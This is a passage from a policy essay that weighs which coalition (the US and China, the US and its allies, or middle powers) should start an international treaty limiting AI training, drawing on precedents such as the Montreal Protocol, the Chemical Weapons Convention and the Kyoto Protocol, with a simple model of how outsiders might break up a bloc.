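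The Euratom settlement suggests a way to combine the last two options. Allied inspectors would do most of the checking and keep sealed copies of the training records. The neutral body would choose some of the copies at random and rerun the recorded training inside the host country, on computers that neither side could tamper with. China would receive the results without entering the building. Nobody has built such computers yet. Until someone does, the neutral staff could count chips and check cabling themselves, since both reveal little about what customers are doing.

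Other allies would soon ask for the same terms. Japan signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970 but did not ratify it until 1976, partly because it wanted inspection rules as favourable as Euratom's. Washington would save time by negotiating at once with all the allies that hold many chips, even if it had to give each of them the concessions that the most reluctant one demanded.

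## Which coalition should come first: rivals, allies or middle powers

An ally can hold out for better inspection terms only once treaty negotiations have begun. No such negotiation on AI training is under way, and its advocates disagree about who should begin it. Scher and colleagues would start with the United States and China. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, would start with the United States and its democratic allies. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would start with the same group and also wants those allies to build frontier models together. Two AI safety organisations, Conjecture and ControlAI, propose a treaty that middle powers would start without either superpower.

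| | Rivals first | Allies first | Middle powers first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | The United States and China | The United States and democratic allies in Asia and Europe | States with a fifth of world GDP and a fifth of world population |
| Inducements | Chips, use of supervised data centres, technical help | Chips, subsidised access to models, perhaps cash | Trade with the bloc, shared losses if an outsider retaliates |
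| Penalties | No chips, sanctions, force as a last resort | Expulsion, loss of chips and software | Export and import bans, then embargo, then force in extreme cases |
| Weakest premise | Both leaders fear advanced AI more than they fear falling behind | Washington restrains its own developers | Members stay together under American pressure |

### Starting with Washington and Beijing

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues gives its two founders, the United States and China, control that no other member could override. Their executive council acts only by consensus, and either founder can veto the technical body that runs the agreement. An amendment binds every member once the council agrees to it, while other members may only recommend changes. A South Korean company that wanted to train a model in the draft's monitored range would need written approval from an American and a Chinese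 on-site inspector. ASML would need the consent of both governments to sell a lithography machine, even to a factory in another member state. The draft treats these machines more strictly than chips because chips become outdated within a few years, whereas a member could use the machines to build its own chip industry and then withdraw.

A state that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters, and the remaining members could still act against it afterwards. *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher and colleagues work, describes the last resort as "narrow, targeted cyber and military operations". Members promise not to retaliate against operations that meet the draft's conditions. If China bombed a Dutch data centre on good evidence of forbidden training, the United States would therefore have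 agreed in advance not to treat the attack as aggression. That is hard to reconcile with NATO's promise of collective defence.

One advantage of starting with the two leaders is that if China, the United States and its close partners all belonged, nobody outside could make state-of-the-art AI chips, and the chips outsiders already owned would gradually wear out. But MIRI accepts that outsiders would cause problems long before they built anything dangerous. Members would have to pay to monitor them, researchers could move to outsiders' countries, and companies free of safety rules could undercut members' companies, which would then lobby their governments to leave the coalition. MIRI's proposed response is to ban imports of outsiders' AI services.

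The plan depends on leaders in Washington and Beijing becoming much more frightened than they are, so Scher and colleagues also sketch a gradual path. The two presidents would first declare, among other things, that neither country would be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals or elections. Officials would then open secure channels, exchange confidential reports on their most consequential systems and give notice of large training runs. They would negotiate limits only after that. The incident channel of September 2026 belongs to the second step, but the two governments agreed on it without first making the cyberattack pledge.

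*The Closing Window* (2026) recommends a similar exchange of data-centre locations and news of internal AI capabilities, partly so that each side can tell when its rival is nearing something dangerous. This information could lead to restraint, but a government could also speed up if it learned it was behind. The gradual path gives officials something useful to do now but does not oblige them to take the next step.

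### Starting with the United States and its allies

O'Keefe, who used to work at OpenAI, models his plan on the nuclear bargain. Members would regulate their own frontier developers to a common safety standard, share the benefits of AI with states that would otherwise miss out, and deny chips and computing services to states that refused to join. The shared benefits would compensate poorer members for accepting the rules, and the denial of chips would prevent countries with lax rules from attracting developers. The scheme would not cover models without dangerous abilities.

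Governments would write the safety standards together and enforce them at home, while international experts and other members checked their work. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to frontier hardware and software. O'Keefe considers generous benefits risky because a state could leave and keep the chips or model weights it had received. He suggests letting poorer members choose among forms of help, including some that are easy to stop, such as subsidised use of a model.

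Belfield's version has a clearer entry rule. An international agency would certify each country's regulation of frontier AI, and only certified countries could import the newest chips. He thinks this would be easier than controlling nuclear exports, because many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has six to 59 manufacturers. He would leave agreements with adversaries until last. He warns that his plan becomes much less attractive if computing power stops driving progress or better algorithms make large clusters unnecessary.

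Both authors wrote in 2024, before Washington turned against international rules for AI. It still denies chips to others, as the plan proposed, but has dropped most of the plan's restraints on American companies. Pax Silica could have started such a club, but CEPA found its entry criteria unclear, and it has no safety standard for members. O'Keefe hoped that formal procedures would check "the unilateral impulses of more powerful member states". The United States acted on such an impulse in June 2026, when it cut off allied users of Fable 5 without consulting their governments.

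Joining an American-led group hasn't protected the Dutch from pressure. Tom's Hardware's *US secures Netherlands for Pax Silica alliance* (2026) reports that the Netherlands joined despite reservations about the MATCH Act, a bill in Congress. Under the bill, foreign companies such as ASML could lose American components, software or customers if they didn't comply with restrictions on business with China.

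China is the other difficulty. O'Keefe leaves open whether non-democracies could join. If China's own chipmakers catch up, the club's main penalty will no longer work against the country that matters most, and the allies will need entry rules that any state could meet. The United States would also have to accept the same tests, or Beijing would see the standard as another embargo.

### Starting without either superpower

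Conjecture and ControlAI reason that middle powers can neither win a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, nor stop one alone. Unless they act together, they can only side with a superpower and hope that it respects their independence after it wins. The two groups propose a treaty whose members would stop exporting AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of their AI services. The penalties would grow as a non-member crossed red lines set in the treaty, up to complete economic isolation. Members would act simultaneously so that a superpower would have to spread its retaliation among them.

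Proponents hope that as the bloc grows, the superpowers' rivalry will eventually pressure them to join. If China joined, for example, the United States would face an embargo by its main competitor as well as its allies, and would have little choice but to follow.

The treaty would take effect when its members had 20 per cent of the world's GDP and 20 per cent of its population. The European Union has roughly 18 per cent of GDP but less than 6 per cent of population. India has about 3.5 per cent of GDP and nearly 18 per cent of population, so the two could bring the treaty into effect by themselves. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia together have about 9 per cent of the world's population, so without India they would also need a group such as Indonesia, Brazil, Nigeria and Bangladesh. India is an unlikely founder because it prefers voluntary guidelines and has joined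 Pax Silica.

GDP and population are also poor measures of how much a coalition could hurt the United States. The EU and India could meet thresholds for both without Taiwan's factories, South Korea's memory or Japan's materials. A starting rule based on shares of the chip supply chain would work better. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, argues for partnerships in which middle powers combine complementary strengths. If they combined their chokepoints, they would meet some of the conditions that the Netherlands could not meet alone, since Washington would find it harder to replace four suppliers than one. But the coalition would need Taiwan and South Korea, which depend on the United States for defence.

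### How earlier treaties treated outsiders

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, chiefly the CFCs then common in refrigerators and spray cans. It took effect in January 1989, once countries accounting for more than two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it. Members soon had to stop importing the chemicals from non-members, and from 1993 most of them also banned non-members' products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. A country that stayed outside would therefore lose customers rather than take them from members with stricter rules. Members could exempt an outsider they found to be following the protocol's limits.

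South Korea, a growing exporter of cars and appliances, joined the Montreal Protocol in 1992. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the members had set up a $160 million fund for poorer countries and promised up to $80 million more if countries like these two joined. By 2009 every UN member belonged. Members seldom had to apply the protocol's bans on trade with non-members, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the bans from that of the money.

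The United States, the largest producer and consumer of CFCs, was part of the Montreal Protocol from the start. American officials had estimated that their country would gain from cutting CFCs even if nobody else did, and the American company DuPont expected to sell the substitutes. The threat to restrict trade with outsiders was believable because carrying it out would cost members little. To carry out a similar threat, middle powers in an AI bloc would have to stop buying from both the United States, the leading producer, and China, which makes the only equally good substitute. Montreal is therefore better evidence for a club that includes at least one superpower than for a bloc aimed at both.

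The Chemical Weapons Convention is a more encouraging precedent for a treaty that starts without the United States. It took effect in April 1997, six months after the 65th state ratified it, and from 2000 it barred trade with non-members in certain weapons ingredients that also have civilian uses, such as in inks. American chemical companies warned that they could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if their country stayed outside. The Senate approved the treaty five days before it took effect. The trade rule was only one reason. American diplomats had also helped write the convention, and Congress had already ordered the army to destroy most of its chemical weapons. The chemical industry stood to lose much less from joining than from staying out. American AI developers would have the opposite interest, since a training limit would restrict their main business.

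The Chemical Weapons Convention's trade restrictions did less to sway governments that valued the weapons. Egypt and North Korea have never joined, and Syria did so in 2013 only after a nerve-gas attack near Damascus and an American threat of air strikes. Taiwan says it will follow the convention but cannot join because most governments do not recognise it as a state, so the restrictions still apply to its companies. An AI treaty that denied chipmaking machines to all non-members would cut off Taiwan, which makes most AI chips, unless it exempted outsiders that follow the rules, as the Montreal Protocol does.

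The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases shows how a country can gain bargaining power when a treaty cannot take effect without it. The protocol required 55 ratifications, including by industrialised states that produced 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States, with 36 per cent, rejected it in 2001. By 2004 the industrialised states that had ratified accounted for about 44 per cent, and only Russia, with 17 per cent, could realistically close the gap. Russia also wanted to join the World Trade Organization, for which it had to agree terms with the European Union. They reached a deal in May 2004, in which the EU stopped insisting that Russia end Gazprom's monopoly on gas exports and accepted a gradual rise in Russian domestic gas prices. Vladimir Putin said the same day that the EU's flexibility would help Russia's attitude to Kyoto.

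Russia ratified that November, and the protocol took effect in February 2005. The exchange worked as a side payment, but it did very little to restrain Russia's emissions. Soviet industry had collapsed since 1990, so Russia's emissions were already far below its limit and it could hope to sell its unused allowance. Russia took no new target after 2012, the year it finally joined the trade organisation.

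### Ten members tip an outsider and nine do not

The size of a bloc can determine whether an outsider joins. Suppose an outsider gains 9 from continuing to train unrestricted models, loses 1 for each treaty member that stops trading with it, and gets 0 from joining. If eight members stop trading with it, it is still 1 ahead by staying out. If nine do, it breaks even and has no reason to join. If ten do, it is 1 behind, so it joins.

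Now suppose the bloc has twelve members, and each would gain 2 if the outsider joined. The outsider would lose 3 by staying out, but it can try to avoid that loss by offering separate deals to individual members. A member that leaves gives up its gain of 2, so it might accept 2.5. Three such deals cost 7.5 and leave nine members in the bloc. Those nine are paying for an embargo that can no longer work, and will probably end it. The outsider then keeps its 9, minus the 7.5 it paid, and is 1.5 ahead.

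| Members | Outsider's result if it stays out | Members it must detach | Cost at 2.5 each | Outsider's result after the deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −1 | 1 | 2.5 | +6.5 |
| 12 | −3 | 3 | 7.5 | +1.5 |
| 13 | −4 | 4 | 10 | −1 |

A thirteenth member would make the bloc too expensive to break up. This assumes that each member expects the others to stay. A member that expects the bloc to fail sees no gain in staying and will leave for almost nothing. A rumour of side deals could therefore do as much damage as the deals themselves.

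Members also differ in importance. If two of the twelve could each impose a loss of 3, and the other ten only 0.6 each, the total would still be 12, but the outsider could reduce it to 9 by detaching one of those two. In an AI bloc, an outsider would gain most by detaching the Netherlands or Taiwan.

It helps if the treaty takes effect only once a set number of countries have joined. Otherwise, the first nine to join would lose trade with the outsider and achieve nothing, so no country would want to go first. If the threshold is thirteen, a government can sign early without losing trade, and when the embargo begins the bloc is already large enough to resist the side deals in the example. The members may never have to impose the embargo, since the outsider in the example does better by joining.

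It is hard to decide how many countries must join before an agreement takes effect. If only thirteen countries are willing to join, each of them can demand concessions in return for its signature, as Russia did. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has a stricter requirement, that 44 named states must ratify it before it takes effect. Nine of them, including the United States, China and Russia, have not ratified it or have withdrawn their ratification, so the treaty is still not in force after 30 years.

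### Pressing members one at a time

American pressure would probably come as threats more often than payments, since a threat that works never has to be carried out. If Washington could withdraw protection or technology worth 4 to an ally, the ally would leave the treaty and give up its gain of 2. Even the thirteen-member bloc would then fail. Thirteen states that depended little on the United States could resist such pressure, but most countries that hold the important chokepoints are American allies or partners.

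Brookings lists several tools that Washington could use against a middle-power effort much milder than an embargo. It could attach conditions to licences for advanced processors, tighten the terms on which allies rent American computing, or use a trade law that allows national-security tariffs on semiconductors. The State Department's draft letter of August 2026 tells signatories of the American AI statement that Pax Silica membership is incompatible with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The passage does not name China, so American diplomats could also apply it to a treaty among allies.

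In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, AI policy writer Anton Leicht praises Conjecture and ControlAI for their honesty about what coercing a superpower would take. But he objects that their strategy has no off-ramps and offers any coalition member "great rewards for defection". He thinks no government with tight budgets and other security worries would accept this strategy for the sake of a global mission.

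One of the proposal's authors has accepted that its first version did not deal with separate American pressure on each member, and suggests very heavy penalties for states that leave. In the invented example, a penalty of 1 would raise what the outsider must offer each member to leave to 3.5. Detaching three of the twelve members would then take 10.5, more than the outsider could gain. But an ally facing an American threat worth 4 would still leave, because it would lose more by staying. A heavier penalty could keep it in, but would also discourage cautious governments from joining. The remaining members would also have to enforce the penalty by cutting trade with a former partner when they had already cut trade with a superpower.

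The author relies more on governments' convictions. Superficial motives would be easy to undermine, but a trade deal could not buy off a government that expected a superpower's superintelligence to end its independence even in the best case. This is true, but very few governments expect that now, and such beliefs would have to survive elections in a dozen countries.

American or Chinese leaders might also accept enormous economic losses to get superintelligence first if they thought it was only a few years away. The author agrees, and says this is why the treaty recognises a right of self-defence against extremely dangerous AI projects. Japan or Poland would then be claiming a right to attack data centres belonging to the United States, which defends them. Outsiders are unlikely to believe such a threat, and an ally that made it would immediately lose much of its protection.

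### Bargaining for access and influence instead

Leicht argues that middle powers should stop trying to govern American AI development, because developers can enlist the US government against European rules that become a real burden. He thinks AI safety advocates in those countries should instead help their governments resist AI-enabled crime and terrorism, protect workers' incomes and write better national strategies. He accepts that countries with strong positions in the chip supply chain have leverage, but says using it to halt AI would be "economically suicidal".

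Others would use that leverage to secure access. Forethought, a research organisation, thinks the United States needs its allies' chips and diplomatic support to beat China, and that the allies should demand access to frontier AI on equal commercial terms in return. They could also host secure data centres for American developers or invest in the companies. If Washington still refused, they should be willing to turn to China, though Forethought admits this is far outside what governments would now consider. Later, they might insist on devices that would let them destroy American data centres if access stopped. Chatham House describes the opposite course, in which a middle power commits fully to one superpower in return for guaranteed access, preferential treatment and security.

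Access would be valuable to many countries, but they would have to use the same leverage to negotiate for it as for a training limit. A government that has promised the United States a steady supply of memory chips cannot also threaten to withhold them if American developers exceed a limit. Helping the United States win an AI race would also make it less interested in stopping the race. An access agreement could still include modest safety terms, such as an ally's right to test a model before its hospitals and armed forces depend on it. Forethought suggests that allies also press for a pause if the United States came close to dominating the world, though it expects Washington might refuse.

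Another proposal is for middle powers to build frontier models themselves. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), whose 29 authors include the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, points out that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. It argues that middle powers could produce competitive models by pooling computing, people and data, and that these models would give them leverage in negotiations over AI.

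The cost may be far beyond what governments have offered. Leicht (2026) estimates in *The Moonshot* that a serious attempt would need about $500 billion over four years and 3 million Nvidia Blackwell-class processors. The European Union's seven planned gigafactories would have less than a quarter of that number if each opened with 100,000 such chips. Leicht expects the United States to buy off members, perhaps by offering Britain data centres and an exemption from export controls. He proposes that each country commit most of its money and infrastructure in a form it could not take back. A restrictive treaty could use a similar commitment, for instance by having members put chips or funds into a joint stockpile and forfeit them on leaving.

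A new frontier AI developer might earn its sponsors a place on a council like the one Scher and colleagues propose. But it would also give negotiators of an AI safety agreement one more advanced project to restrain, whose owners had just spent hundreds of billions of dollars to catch up.

### Signing early and starting late

A limit led by either the rivals or the allies would require the US government to change its position, and a middle-power embargo would have to survive US opposition. The middle powers and allies could still write the first treaty if they dropped the embargo and made the demanding parts conditional. They would sign a training limit now, but it would take effect only once the signatories held a set share of the world's computing capacity.

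Shares of compute suit this purpose better than GDP. Abecassis and colleagues put the American share at about 75 per cent and China's at 15. All countries other than the United States therefore hold about 25 per cent, and all countries other than China about 85. A limit that took effect only once its signatories held 90 per cent would need both, so neither superpower would have to restrain its developers while the other carried on. Japan would not have to shrink Noetra under a treaty that the United States had not joined. But each superpower would have a veto, and the test-ban treaty shows how long a veto can hold up an agreement.

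Without waiting for the ban to take effect, members of that treaty have built more than 300 stations and laboratories to detect nuclear explosions, and the network detected all of North Korea's tests. An AI treaty could likewise require only a few members to start preparations and many more to bring its limit into force. Once ten or so states with large data centres had joined, they could begin keeping chip registers, training inspectors and testing the monitoring equipment on one another.

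American companies would lose nothing when those preparations began, so Washington would have less reason to punish an ally for taking part, although the draft letter on "duplicative" groups suggests it might object anyway. China could send observers without first accepting an American-led club. If the two superpowers later became frightened enough to want a limit, they would already have a text their allies had helped write and inspectors who had worked in a dozen countries. They would probably rewrite parts of the text, and the allies would then have to decide which of their own terms to defend.
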